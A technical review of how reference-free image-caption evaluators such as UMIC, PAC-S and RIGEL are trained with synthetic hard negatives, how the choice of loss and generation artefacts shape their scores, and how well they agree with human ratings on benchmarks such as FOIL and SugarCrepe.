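Lee and colleagues give an example of a partly correct caption that UMIC scored low. The photograph shows somebody breaking a bottle with a baseball bat, and the candidate caption is "a man swinging a baseball bat at a ball". People rated it 0.450 on a scale from 0 to 1, and UMIC gave it 0.094. UMIC scored the "three giraffes" caption higher than this one, although people rated it lower. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to the object detector, which failed to detect the bat. The margin loss does little to correct such a mistake, because it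 is zero as long as the correct caption scores at least 0.2 above the others, even if every caption for the image scores low.

Li and colleagues make the same point about reward models, which are evaluators used to train other models: a score of 0.8 for one prompt doesn't mean the same as 0.8 for another. Their loss reduces the problem by comparing each correct caption with the negatives of every image in the batch. A margin loss can also compare captions across images.

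With a margin loss, how far one caption outscores another is a poor measure of how much better it is. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the training data contains many similar photographs of giraffes that the evaluator can't tell apart. "Two giraffes" is the correct caption and "three giraffes" the negative in 75% of the comparisons, and the reverse is true in the other 25%. Until "two giraffes" leads by 0.2, widening its lead lowers the loss in the 75% and raises it by the same amount in the 25%. Beyond 0.2, the loss in the 75% is already zero, but the loss in the 25% keeps rising. The average loss is therefore lowest at a lead of exactly 0.2, and the same would be true if the split were 95% to 5%.

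The logistic loss does distinguish these cases. With β = 1 and unbounded scores, the lead that minimizes it is log(75/25), or about 1.1, in the first case and log(95/5), or about 2.9, in the second. But this lead measures how consistently the training data prefers one caption, not how much better that caption is, so even a tiny grammatical mistake produces a very large lead if it always appears in the negative.

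Ranking and contrastive losses train an evaluator to order captions, so equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in quality. This doesn't affect Kendall's tau, which uses only the order, but it can distort a captioning system's average score or a reward that adds the score to other terms.

### Larger margins for similar captions

A fixed margin treats all negatives alike. Liu and colleagues instead scale the margin to the similarity between captions in HN-CLIP, their method for matching images to long captions. They keep the softmax loss but raise each negative's score before computing it:

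adjusted score = *S*(negative) + γ*G*

*G* is the cosine similarity between the text vectors of the negative and the correct caption, and γ is normally 0.5. The correct caption now has to lead by about γ*G* before the negative's share starts to shrink. The method treats *G* as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so the model can't reduce the loss directly by making the two text vectors less similar.

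On DOCCI, a collection of long image descriptions, the average similarity between two captions is 0.84, and the average similarity between a caption and its closest match is 0.93. These give margins of 0.42 and about 0.47. CLIP multiplies scores by about 100 before the softmax, so this small difference has a large effect. If CLIP scores the closest match and an average caption equally against the image, the loss pushes the closest match's score down e^4.5, or about 90, times as strongly.

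This keeps training active after the standard loss has almost vanished. In every epoch, at least 26% of the batches still produced a noticeable loss. The next table shows how often the trained models retrieved the right image for a caption. The models for Urban-1K were trained on a different set of captions.

| Strength of the margin (γ) | DOCCI | DCI, full-length captions | Urban-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
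| 0 (standard loss) | 86.5% | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 78.9% | 90.2% |
| 1.0 | 88.0% | 80.1% | 88.2% |

The margins improve results on test images like those in training but worsen them somewhat on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues also tried computing the similarities with a frozen copy of the original text encoder. Results were worse on every test set, apparently because the margins no longer shrank as the model learned to separate the captions.

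Giving larger margins to captions that are more similar to the correct one has two drawbacks for a caption evaluator. The most similar captions include paraphrases that are also true of the image, so these false negatives get the largest margins. A caption with one wrong word also gets a larger margin than an unrelated caption, although people would usually rate it higher. The second drawback doesn't matter for search, where the system only has to rank the right caption first. An evaluator also has to grade the wrong captions, so it would be better served by margins that grow with the severity of the error, similar to the graded labels that Juraska and colleagues used for translations.

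### Separate scores for different faults

Severity is hard to express when one score covers every kind of fault. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ELIQ*, split the score for a related task, which is judging pictures made by image generators. Their evaluator gives one score for visual quality and one for how well the picture matches the prompt. They started from 1,200 good generated pictures and made three kinds of negative:

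- **Technical.** The picture has noise, compression damage or malformed structures.
- **Aesthetic.** Its composition or colours are worse.
- **Alignment.** The picture is unchanged but paired with the wrong prompt.

Each kind of negative has its own margin loss. The technical and aesthetic negatives must each score below the original in visual quality, and the mismatched prompt must score below the right one in alignment. Li, Xu and colleagues keep both visual comparisons instead of using only the harder negative, which would leave the easier one with no gradient. They also avoid labels that their method can't guarantee, so in an earlier training stage a technically damaged picture counts as bad only in technical quality, since its composition may be fine.

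With all three kinds of negative, the visual score had a rank correlation of 0.801 with people's ratings, and the alignment score had one of 0.717. Leaving out any one kind lowered these correlations only slightly, to 0.787–0.796 for the visual score and 0.710–0.715 for the alignment score. The alignment correlation was still 0.710 without mismatched prompts, so most of it must come from the large pretrained model underneath.

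UMIC has a separate margin term for each of its four types of negative caption, but all four terms act on the same score. If grammar and accuracy had separate scores, a caption with a repeated word would have to score lower than the original only on grammar, and one with a swapped keyword only on accuracy.

### Labels for single words

UMIC's loss also leaves some of the information from the rules unused. When a program changes "woman" to "boy" in "a woman hugging a girl who is holding a suitcase", it can record which word is wrong, but the loss uses only the fact that the whole caption is worse. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) criticise reward models for giving a text a single label regardless of length. Their model instead judges every token (a word or part of a word). It learns from synthetic hard negatives, which need no labelling by hand because the program made the changes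 itself.

In the suitcase caption, "boy" would have the label 0 and the other nine words the label 1. Suppose the model gives "boy" a 70% probability of being right and every other word 95%. With binary cross-entropy, the loss for "boy" is −log 0.30, or about 1.20, while the other nine words add 0.46 in total, so most of the correction applies to "boy". With a single label for the whole caption, the model has to infer which of the ten words caused the lower score.

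Labels can also cover longer pieces of text. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) trains a model to detect invented details in whole sentences or parts of sentences. The model processes the text once and predicts a label at the last token of each piece, and the loss ignores all other positions.

Word labels suit keyword swaps best. Removing a word leaves nothing to label, and shuffling a caption makes no particular word wrong. A caption taken from another image may contain words that also fit this one, and the rule doesn't identify them. For example, Lee and colleagues print the hard negative "A very small cute child by a suitcase", in which "suitcase" is correct. Word labels don't prevent false negatives either, since a replacement that is still true also gets the label 0.

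A developer also has to decide how to combine the word scores into a caption score. Averaging them would give a ten-word caption with one wrong word a score of about 0.9, which may be far too high if the wrong word is the subject of the sentence.

### The ideal score as a ratio

Li and colleagues prove what a model with no practical limits would learn from the logistic loss. Their model scores a caption with a linear head, a weighted sum of the numbers a frozen image–text model produces for it. Training uses batches of eight images, each with a correct caption and a negative. The loss compares every correct caption with every negative in the batch, for a total of 64 comparisons.

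Let *a* and *b* be two image–caption pairs, such as one photograph with "two giraffes" and another with "a red bus". *P*(*a*) is the share of correct examples that are *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the share of negatives that are *a*. The best scores follow in four steps:

1. **Count the comparisons.** If the program draws the correct example and the negative independently, *a* is the correct one and *b* the negative with probability *P*(*a*)*Q*(*b*). The reverse has probability *P*(*b*)*Q*(*a*).
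2. **Add up the loss.** With δ = *s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*), the two cases together contribute *P*(*a*)*Q*(*b*) log(1 + e^(−βδ)) + *P*(*b*)*Q*(*a*) log(1 + e^(βδ)).
3. **Find the minimum.** The slope of this sum is zero when βδ = log [ *P*(*a*)*Q*(*b*) / (*P*(*b*)*Q*(*a*)) ]. The sum is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so this is the only minimum.
4. **Separate *a* from *b*.** The right-hand side equals log [ *P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*) ] − log [ *P*(*b*) / *Q*(*b*) ].

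One formula for the score gives the best difference for every two pairs at once:

*s*(*a*) = (1/β) log [ *P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*) ] + *C*

This is Li and colleagues' Proposition 1. The constant *C* is the same for all images because the loss compares captions across images. If it compared only captions of the same image, each image could have its own constant. Binary cross-entropy leads to the same ratio but fixes the constant. With four negatives for each correct caption, the ideal *z* is log(*P*/*Q*) − log 4.

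If the negatives are random captions, this ratio gives the pointwise mutual information described earlier. For any choice of negatives, the ratio reflects quality only to the extent that quality distinguishes them from the correct examples.

The proof makes three main assumptions. First, the model can give any score to any pair, so nothing it learns about one caption affects another. Second, the averages are over unlimited data. Third, every pair that can occur as a correct example can also occur as a negative, and vice versa. Li and colleagues' data violates the third assumption, because a caption taken from another image never occurs as a correct example for this one. For such a pair, the ratio is zero and the ideal score is minus infinity. In practice, the limits of the model and a penalty on large weights keep the scores finite. UMIC's margin loss avoids this problem because it falls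 to zero once the correct caption's score leads by 0.2.

The result also excludes comparisons between a caption and its own edited copy, since the program doesn't draw the two independently. These same-caption comparisons make up eight of the 64 in a batch. Li and colleagues show their effect with two possible captions for an image. The first is the correct example 80% of the time, and the edit always turns one caption into the other. With only comparisons between independent examples, the first caption would lead the second by log 16, or about 2.8. With only same-caption comparisons, it would lead by log 4, or about 1.4. With the two kinds mixed as in a batch of eight, it leads by log 11, or about 2.4.

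UMIC compares each caption only with its own negatives. Three of its four rules for generating those negatives edit the caption itself.

### Why artefacts affect the score

A generation artefact is a regularity left by the rule that made the negatives. Suppose that a keyword rule overuses rare words, so that they appear in 30% of negatives but only 1% of correct captions. If rare words are independent of everything else within each group, the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum, and a rare word contributes

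log(0.01 / 0.30) ≈ −3.4

A caption without a rare word gains log(0.99 / 0.70), or about 0.35.

To compare this with the effect of accuracy, suppose that 95% of the correct examples are true of their images, and that 50% of the negatives are too, because their only fault is bad grammar or because they are false negatives. A true caption then gains log(0.95 / 0.50), or about 0.64, and a false one loses log(0.50 / 0.05), or about 2.30. With β = 1 and *C* = 0, the ideal scores are:

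| Caption | Without a rare word | With a rare word |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.99 | −2.76 |
| False | −1.96 | −5.70 |

A true caption with a rare word, such as "an okapi standing in a field", gets a lower score than a false caption made of common words. More data wouldn't help, because these scores already minimize this loss with these negatives.

Same-caption pairs don't remove the artefact. If the correct caption and the negative contain rare words independently, only the negative has one in 0.30 × 0.99, or 29.7%, of the comparisons, and only the correct caption has one in 0.01 × 0.70, or 0.7%. The first case is about 42 times as common, so the logistic loss again favours captions without rare words. The margin loss does too, but only until the score gap reaches 0.2. Same-caption pairs do keep equal anything the edit leaves unchanged. Swapping one word for another doesn't change the word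 count, so these comparisons don't train the evaluator to prefer short or long captions.

A real evaluator can't score every pair freely. Corollary 1 in Li and colleagues' paper describes their linear head. Let *h* be the list of numbers that the frozen model produces for an image and caption, *d* the difference between the lists for a correct caption and a negative, and *w* the head's weights. With a simple penalty of strength λ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

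*w* = (β / λ) × average of [ σ(−β *w*·*d*) *d* ]

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the factor σ(−β *w*·*d*) is the probability that the head puts the pair in the wrong order. The weights are an average of the differences between correct captions and negatives, in which the pairs the head is most likely to misorder count most. If one of the numbers in *h* is 1 for captions with a rare word and 0 for all others, its average difference is 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29, so training from zero weights will first give that number a negative weight.

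Li and colleagues edit human captions by rule instead of having a language model write the negatives, because model-written negatives would also differ in author, length and style, and the head would learn those differences. In their experiments, changing the form of the loss altered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, so a different loss is unlikely to fix a problem in the negatives.

One remedy is to make a feature equally common in correct captions and negatives, as Momeni and colleagues did with word counts. Li and colleagues use length as an example to show that equal totals are not enough. The table below gives their numbers as shares of all correct captions and of all negatives, with invented topics.

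| Topic and length | Correct captions | Negatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffes, short | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Giraffes, long | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |
| Baseball, short | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |
| Baseball, long | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Half the captions in each group are short, so length alone doesn't distinguish the negatives from the correct captions. But a model that also recognises the topic can identify most of the negatives without judging whether the captions are true. The program would have to match length within each topic to prevent this.

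## How well the trained evaluators agree with people

A low training loss doesn't guarantee that an evaluator ranks captions as people do, so researchers also compare its scores with human ratings.

### UMIC's results

UMIC is a small model with about 110 million parameters. Lee and colleagues started from the 12-layer version of UNITER and trained it on COCO captions with a batch size of 320 and a learning rate of 0.000002. They trained for at most 4,000 steps, which is about three passes through the data, or fewer if the batch size includes the negatives. One pass took about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They repeated the training five times but don't report how much the results varied.

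The table gives Kendall's tau for the first three test sets and accuracy for PASCAL-50S.

| Evaluator | Needs references | Flickr8k | Composite | CapEval1k | PASCAL-50S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | yes | 0.286 | 0.439 | 0.238 | 73.4% |
| CIDEr | yes | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.307 | 76.1% |
| SPICE | yes | 0.457 | 0.486 | 0.279 | 73.6% |
| ViLBERTScore | yes | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.352 | 79.6% |
| VIFIDEL | no | 0.336 | 0.191 | 0.143 | 70.0% |
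| UNITER without UMIC's training | no | 0.431 | 0.554 | 0.299 | 84.7% |
| UMIC | no | 0.468 | 0.561 | 0.328 | 85.1% |

UMIC agrees with people much more closely than VIFIDEL, an earlier reference-free metric that compares the caption's words with the names of the objects in the image. ViLBERTScore uses a network to process each sentence together with the image, then compares the candidate's words with those of the references.

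In their abstract, Lee and colleagues claim that UMIC agrees with people better than all earlier metrics that need several references. Their own table contradicts this, because ViLBERTScore does better on Flickr8k and CapEval1k. (They do mention the exception when they discuss the table.)

UMIC's lead over the other metrics is also uneven. On Flickr8k, UMIC scores about the same as BERT-TBR, a text-only metric that reaches 0.467. On CapEval1k, its lead of 0.021 over CIDEr could be due to chance. The reported p-values can't rule this out, since they test only whether each correlation differs from zero.

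UMIC agrees with human judgments clearly better than the overlap metrics do on Composite and PASCAL-50S, although the overlap metrics had an advantage on Composite because some candidates are identical to one of the references. But UNITER already did better than the overlap metrics on both test sets before Lee and colleagues trained it on synthetic negatives, so most of UMIC's lead comes from UNITER rather than from that training.

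### What the negatives added

UMIC's training raised tau by only 0.037 on Flickr8k, 0.007 on Composite and 0.029 on CapEval1k. Turning one discordant pair into a concordant one changes *C* − *D* by two, so a rise of 0.029 means that UMIC ranks about 1.5 more pairs in every 100 the way people do. On PASCAL-50S, the gain of 0.4 percentage points is 16 pairs out of 4,000, which could easily be chance.

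The gain on Flickr8k is probably real, because the test set has more than 5,000 captions. However, most of the bad captions there are unrelated to the image, so the result is weak evidence for the keyword and grammar rules. CapEval1k is a better test of those rules because captioning models wrote all of its captions. But it is small, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Even a real gain may not come from the hard negatives. UMIC's training also trained the model further on COCO captions, and Lee and colleagues didn't train a version on the same captions with only random negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues included a similar control for NegCLIP and found that further training alone changed CLIP's results. Lee and colleagues also didn't test UMIC with any of the four rules left out, so their results don't show which rules helped.

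Two case studies in the UMIC paper show that tau can stay the same when a score improves. Training brought the score for the "three giraffes" caption much closer to the human rating. The score for "a man swinging a baseball bat at a ball" was far too low and hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.094. People rank the baseball caption higher, but UNITER (before training) and UMIC (after training) both rank the giraffe caption higher. The pair is discordant both times, so the better giraffe score doesn't raise tau.

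CIDEr happens to rank this pair correctly, with 0.866 for the giraffes and 1.205 for the bat. Better negatives can't easily correct UMIC's error, because its training doesn't change the object detector that missed the bat.

### Machine captions as negatives

A developer can also use the output of captioning systems as negatives, as Cui and colleagues did. *LCEval* examines how much the choice of system matters. Its evaluator compares the candidate caption with reference captions in wording, meaning and sentence structure, and estimates the probability that a person wrote the candidate. It doesn't use the image. Human ratings had a small part in the training, because the developers stopped training when the evaluator agreed most with the Flickr8k ratings.

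They trained one version on the captions of each of three systems. The weakest system supplied the most useful negatives, although they had expected the best system to do so. On Composite, tau was 0.421 with negatives from the weakest system, 0.417 with the middle one and 0.403 with the strongest. Using all three gave 0.418, despite 50% more training captions.

The most likely explanation is that Composite's machine captions come from old systems and contain crude errors, and the weakest captioner's output is the most similar to them. But the differences are small and don't fully carry over to PASCAL-50S. On pairs of two machine captions there, the versions trained on a single system chose correctly 67.7 to 69.7% of the time, and the version trained on all three only 65.4%.

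Training on machine captions also did not prepare LCEval well to detect single wrong words. In one test, a program replaced the person in a correct caption, for example changing "a single man" to "a woman". LCEval scored the correct caption higher 81.2% of the time, compared with 84.9% for BLEU-1 and 89.9% for CIDEr. LCEval's developers suggest adding deliberately altered captions to the training data.

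### Adding correct captions instead

Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, improved the positives instead. Their evaluator, PAC-S, is CLIP after further training on COCO and on generated data. For each COCO image, the captioning model BLIP wrote an extra caption. For each human caption, the image generator Stable Diffusion made an extra picture. The loss is a weighted sum of three softmax contrastive losses:

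loss = *L*(real image, human caption) + 0.05 × *L*(generated image, human caption) + 0.1 × *L*(real image, generated caption)

CLIP still has to match each image to its own caption among the 256 in the batch, so the negatives are random captions. Training changes only the last layer of each of CLIP's two encoders.

The next table compares PAC-S with CLIPScore and UMIC. All correlations are tau-c, multiplied by 100. The Polaris results come from the survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025).

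| Evaluator | Flickr8k | Composite | Polaris | PASCAL-50S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 46.8 | about 60.6 | 49.8 | 85.1% |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 80.9% |
| PAC-S | 54.3 | 55.7 | 52.3 | 82.4% |

UMIC's figure for Composite is an estimate. Lee and colleagues report a tau-b of 56.1, which the survey mistakenly lists as tau-c. On Composite, tau-c is about 8% higher than tau-b (CLIPScore has a tau-c of 53.8 and a tau-b of 49.8), and converting UMIC's score puts it well ahead of PAC-S instead of level with it. Part of this lead may come from familiarity with the data, since about half of Composite's images are from COCO, and some of its human captions may have been in UMIC's training data.

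PAC-S beats CLIPScore on three of the four test sets. On PASCAL-50S, it improved most on pairs of correct human captions, from 55.9% to 60.6%. However, the comparison is with CLIP before any further training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the generated data from that of ordinary COCO captions. Sarto and colleagues also chose the weights 0.05 and 0.1 for the best average across datasets, apparently including the test sets, which would slightly inflate PAC-S's results.

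The Polaris result is the least favourable to UMIC. Polaris contains human ratings of captions written by ten captioning models and by people, and UMIC's scores agree with these ratings less than CIDEr's do (52.1). UMIC's strong results on Composite and PASCAL-50S therefore don't guarantee good results on newer captions.

### Judges built on language models

Most of the strongest evaluators now use multimodal language models, which can process images as well as text. FLEUR, for example, prompts the open model LLaVA to grade a caption. It then averages the possible grades, weighting each by the probability LLaVA assigns it.

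*RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge on human ratings. Its small output layer covers only the grades 1 to 5, whereas a language model normally spreads its probabilities over about 100,000 tokens. Koyama and colleagues first train this layer to reproduce the probabilities that the original model gives those grades, then freeze it and adjust the model underneath to fit the ratings. If RIGEL gives a caption a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, the average is 4.2, which becomes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

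The ratings for images come from Spica, which *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* introduced. It contains 333,397 judgements by 2,360 people. The same paper's evaluator, Pearl, was also trained on Spica but uses no large language model. At the five cents per judgement that Lee and colleagues paid, that many judgements would cost about $17,000, so price is no longer a strong reason to avoid human ratings altogether.

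The table gives tau-c, multiplied by 100, for the reference-free version of each evaluator. The FOIL test pairs each COCO caption with a copy that has one wrong word, and the score is how often the evaluator ranks the original higher.

| Evaluator | Flickr8k | Composite | FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 53.8 | 87.2% |
| PAC-S | 54.3 | 55.7 | 89.9% |
| Pearl | 56.6 | 58.4 | 96.7% |
| FLEUR | 53.0 | 63.5 | 96.8% |
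| DISCODE | 58.1 | 64.9 | 98.2% |
| RIGEL | 59.9 | 64.3 | 98.7% |

A 2025 survey by Sarto and colleagues found that no metric was best on every dataset, and this is still true, but the newer evaluators are clearly better than CLIPScore. RIGEL's FOIL result is the most relevant to UMIC's keyword rule, because RIGEL was trained on human ratings, with no keyword swaps, and still almost always detects the single wrong word in a FOIL caption.

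In RIGEL's own tests, using ratings raised its tau-c on Flickr8k from 22.6 to 59.9. The new output layer added only 0.5 points, since training the underlying model on ratings without it gave 59.4. Ratings helped less on Composite, where they raised tau-c from 57.4 to 64.3. FLEUR reaches 53.0 on Flickr8k with prompting alone, so a judge doesn't always need ratings to do well.

*ITIScore*, another 2026 paper on caption evaluation, still calls the agreement between such judges and people insufficient. The judges are also expensive to run, so some developers still build small evaluators with synthetic negatives. *BEiTScore* (2026) uses a method similar to UMIC's. A language model writes fluent captions with a wrong detail, a program corrupts the text of other captions, and a retrieval model finds wrong captions that closely match the image. The language model's errors include wrong numbers and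 spatial relations, which UMIC's keyword rule can't produce. The program also sorts the retrieved captions into easy, medium and hard.

### Long captions

Most of these results are for captions of about ten words. The survey also examined longer ones by scoring the output of multimodal models on COCO images. When LLaVA-1.5's captions grew from an average of 14.5 words to 49.5, its CIDEr score fell from 69.6 to 0.3. CLIP-based scores changed little, and Sarto and colleagues conclude that they remain reliable for long captions.

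However, a stable score doesn't show that an evaluator agrees with people, and this comparison included no human ratings of the captions. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. One model's captions in the survey averaged 124 words, so an evaluator with CLIP's limit would not process the end of many of them.

*SPECS* does compare scores with human ratings of long captions. The test has 100 images with five machine descriptions each.

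| Evaluator | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| NegCLIP | 0.062 |
| PAC-S | 0.112 |
| CLIPScore | 0.172 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.269 |
| SPECS | 0.408 |
| FLEUR | 0.425 |
| DCScore (uses GPT-4o and references) | 0.533 |

On these long captions, CLIPScore and PAC-S do worse than BLEU-4, an overlap metric from 2002. NegCLIP does worst of all, although it was trained on negatives with swapped phrases. That training helped it with word order in short captions but evidently wasn't enough for grading long ones.

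SPECS uses a version of CLIP that can read 248 tokens, and it learns from captions that grow one detail at a time. Suppose the caption so far is "two giraffes stand in a field". Adding the true detail "near a wooden fence" should raise the score, while adding "with a red umbrella" from another image's caption should lower it. If *c* is the caption so far and *c*⁺ the caption with the true detail, the loss for true details is

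loss = max(0, *S*(*c*) − *S*(*c*⁺) + ε)

The margin ε is the average rise in score over the batch, so it changes during training. A similar loss covers the false details. After training, 95.4% of true details raised the score, up from 58.6%, and 90.4% of false details lowered it, up from 77.0%.

The developers acknowledge that the false details are easy negatives, because they come from random images. In 90% of cases the program also shuffles their words so that they don't accidentally form a correct caption. The loss for true details is weighted ten times as heavily as the loss for false ones. This suggests that much of SPECS's success comes from learning that a more complete caption is better, which a model can't learn from any of UMIC's negatives. However, the developers report correlations with human judgments only for the final model, so the contribution of each part is uncertain.

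SPECS needs less than 1/200 of FLEUR's computation, but the training damaged the model for other uses. Its accuracy at ordinary image classification fell from 59.9% to 11.0%. Its accuracy at finding the right caption among long descriptions fell from 75.8% to 0.3%, because some caption vectors had become similar to a large number of images. The developers recommend SPECS only for captions longer than about 60 tokens, and CLIP for shorter ones.

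### Hard negatives for descriptions of movement

Evaluators for other kinds of data give a clearer before-and-after test of hard negatives. *Can Motion-Language Models Ground Structure?* (Tan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators that score how well a sentence describes a recorded human movement. Its benchmark, STRIDE, pairs each correct description with a copy that reverses the order of events, swaps left and right, or replaces an action. It has 4,269 such pairs, plus 1,600 in which the wrong description belongs to another movement.

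An evaluator might choose the correct description just because it reads better. To correct for this, Tan and colleagues show the evaluator the same two sentences with an unrelated movement. If *a* is its accuracy with the right movement and *b* is how often it still picks the original sentence with the unrelated one, the score is

Δ = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A Δ of 0 means that the movement made no difference, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The evaluator TMR picked the sentence with the right order of events 70.4% of the time. It picked the same sentences 49.4% of the time when given an unrelated movement, so its Δ is about 0.42. When the wrong sentences described entirely different movements, its Δ was 0.91. As with images, recognising the general content is much easier than checking the details.

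Tan and colleagues trained three evaluators further with altered descriptions as hard negatives, and for one of them also added altered movements. TMR's Δ rose from 0.416 to 0.536 for the order of events, but only from 0.424 to 0.435 for left and right. The SnapMoGen evaluator's Δ rose from 0.927 to 0.935 for order and from 0.435 to 0.496 for left and right. The HumanML3D evaluator initially did slightly worse on left and right than if it had ignored the difference, with a Δ of −0.041, which rose to 0.127. None of the three became worse at finding the correct description in a search.

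Detection of replaced actions improved less, and some evaluators got worse at it. Tan and colleagues suggest that random descriptions already serve as this kind of negative because they usually mention a different action, but they seldom describe the same movement with left and right swapped. Hard negatives would then help most with distinctions that are rare in ordinary training data. The evidence is limited to one training run per setting and to edits much like those in the training data, and Tan and colleagues didn't check whether the improved evaluators agree better with human ratings.

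## How wording alone can give a negative away

A program that alters a caption often leaves clues in the text. The altered caption may be less fluent or plausible than the original, differ from it in length, or contain rare words. A model can then recognise the negative without the image, as Cui and colleagues' classifier did by relying on rare words.

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant". A rule that swaps two nouns turns this into "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant". Fences can't look at things, so a reader can reject the second caption without seeing the photograph.

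Suppose an evaluator ignores the image and gives every plausible sentence 0.8 and every absurd one 0.5. When a correct caption is paired with an absurd negative, the caption scores 0.3 higher. That is more than UMIC's margin of 0.2, so the loss is zero and the evaluator learns nothing more from the pair. Yet it would also give 0.8 to "a man standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", which is false.

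Such clues can appear in the training data, the test data or both. In training data, they let the evaluator lower its loss without learning to compare the caption with the image. In test data, they raise the score of any evaluator that is sensitive to wording, however it was trained.

Clues in a negative's wording are harmful when the negative should lose points for inaccuracy, as with keyword swaps. UMIC's two grammar rules are an exception, because an evaluator should detect broken grammar from the text.

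### FOIL and its re-analysis

The FOIL test of single wrong words shows how easily developers can miss such clues. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, built it in four steps, several of which were meant to keep clues out of the text:

1. **Pair similar words.** They took 73 of COCO's object names and paired those from the same broad group, such as "bicycle" and "motorcycle". This gave 472 pairs, each with an original word and a replacement.
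2. **Split the pairs.** They used 256 pairs for the training captions and the other 216 for the test captions, so a model couldn't simply memorise which word replaces which.
3. **Make false captions.** The program replaced a noun only if at least two people had mentioned it for that image. The replacement couldn't be an object that annotators had marked in the image.
4. **Keep the hardest one.** A captioning system, Neuraltalk, estimated how probable each altered caption was for the image, and the program kept the most probable.

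A model had to label single captions as correct or wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Shekhar and colleagues trained a text-only baseline, an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word), which scored 55.62%. They concluded that language bias was minimal. The best model given the images reached only 64.14%, compared with about 93% for people.

Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, got a very different result with a simpler text-only model. They gave a small network the words in each caption, without their order, and it classified 89.33% of the captions correctly. Their own text-only LSTM got 85.07%. Adding features from a standard image network to the words didn't help (88.42%), but adding COCO's counts of the objects in each picture raised accuracy to 96.45%.

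They also estimated which word most influenced each decision. In 96.56% of cases it was the replaced noun. In "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", for example, the most influential word was "ball".

FOIL's design helps explain this. Every caption appears once unchanged and once with a single noun replaced, so all the other words are equally common in correct and wrong captions. Only the new noun, or its fit with the rest of the sentence, can give the caption away. Splitting the pairs between training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because 70 of the 73 names serve as replacements in the training set and 71 in the test set. As an invented example, if "ball" occurs in 900 wrong captions and 100 correct ones, a model that calls every caption with "ball" wrong will be right about 90% of them, whichever word "ball" replaced. Unusual combinations, such as a ball and newspaper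 boxes, could also help the model, and Madhyastha and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

The first LSTM labelled 86% of the correct captions as correct, but also 75% of the wrong ones, so it had learned little beyond a default answer. The design doesn't explain why it missed the pattern. The model may have been poorly trained. The two groups may also have used different versions of the data, since Madhyastha and colleagues report 75,278 wrong captions in the noun test set and the original paper reports 99,480. A text-only baseline gives only a lower bound on how much information leaks through the wording, since a stronger model may find more.

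Madhyastha and colleagues report that FOIL's developers acknowledged the bias and were working on a fix. The re-analysis found no such bias in companion sets that replace verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

The leak matters most for models trained on FOIL's own training captions. CLIPScore and RIGEL weren't trained on them, so they can't have learned which nouns FOIL overuses as replacements. Their high FOIL results could still be partly due to replacements that make a sentence sound odd.

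### Plausibility and grammar

Hsieh and colleagues tested directly whether odd sentences give negatives away. They used two text-only models, neither trained on those negatives. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other estimates how grammatical it is. Each chose the caption it scored higher. Compared with 17 versions of CLIP on ten tasks from three earlier benchmarks, a text-only model came first on nine.

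The table shows six of these tasks. The first three are from the benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and the other three are from VL-Checklist, which Doveh and colleagues used. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on word order and 50% of the time on the rest.

| Task | Plausibility model | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, COCO | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
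| Relations | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| VL-Checklist, objects | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| VL-Checklist, attributes | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-Checklist, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own results for CLIP on word order and relations were slightly higher, but still below the better text-only model.

To remove the clues, Hsieh and colleagues built a new test set, SugarCrepe, in three stages:

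1. **Write better negatives.** ChatGPT replaced, swapped or added one thing in each caption, with instructions to keep the sentence fluent and logical.
2. **Check them against the images.** People removed negatives that were still true. For example, changing "child" to "girl" in "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" may not make the caption false.
3. **Balance what is left.** For each pair, the program calculated how much higher the plausibility model scored the correct caption than the negative, and did the same for the grammar model. It then discarded pairs until positive and negative differences were equally common.

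In the third stage, the program plots each pair of captions as a point in a square, using the two differences, each between −1 and 1, as coordinates. It divides the square into 100 × 100 cells and matches each cell with the one on the opposite side of the centre. Suppose that 30 pairs lie in the cell around (0.31, 0.15) and 12 in the cell around (−0.31, −0.15). The program keeps all 12 and a random 12 of the 30. Each text-only model then scores the correct caption higher in exactly half of these 24 pairs.

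SugarCrepe contains 7,512 pairs. On every type of edit, the plausibility model gets between 49% and 50% right and the grammar model gets 50%. In a comparison of 100 swaps, a human judge found ChatGPT's version more sensible than the rule-based version in 68 cases and less sensible in 4.

The caption about the woman at the fence, however, became "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". This is plausible, but it may be a false negative, because if the fence is between them, each is behind it from the other's point of view.

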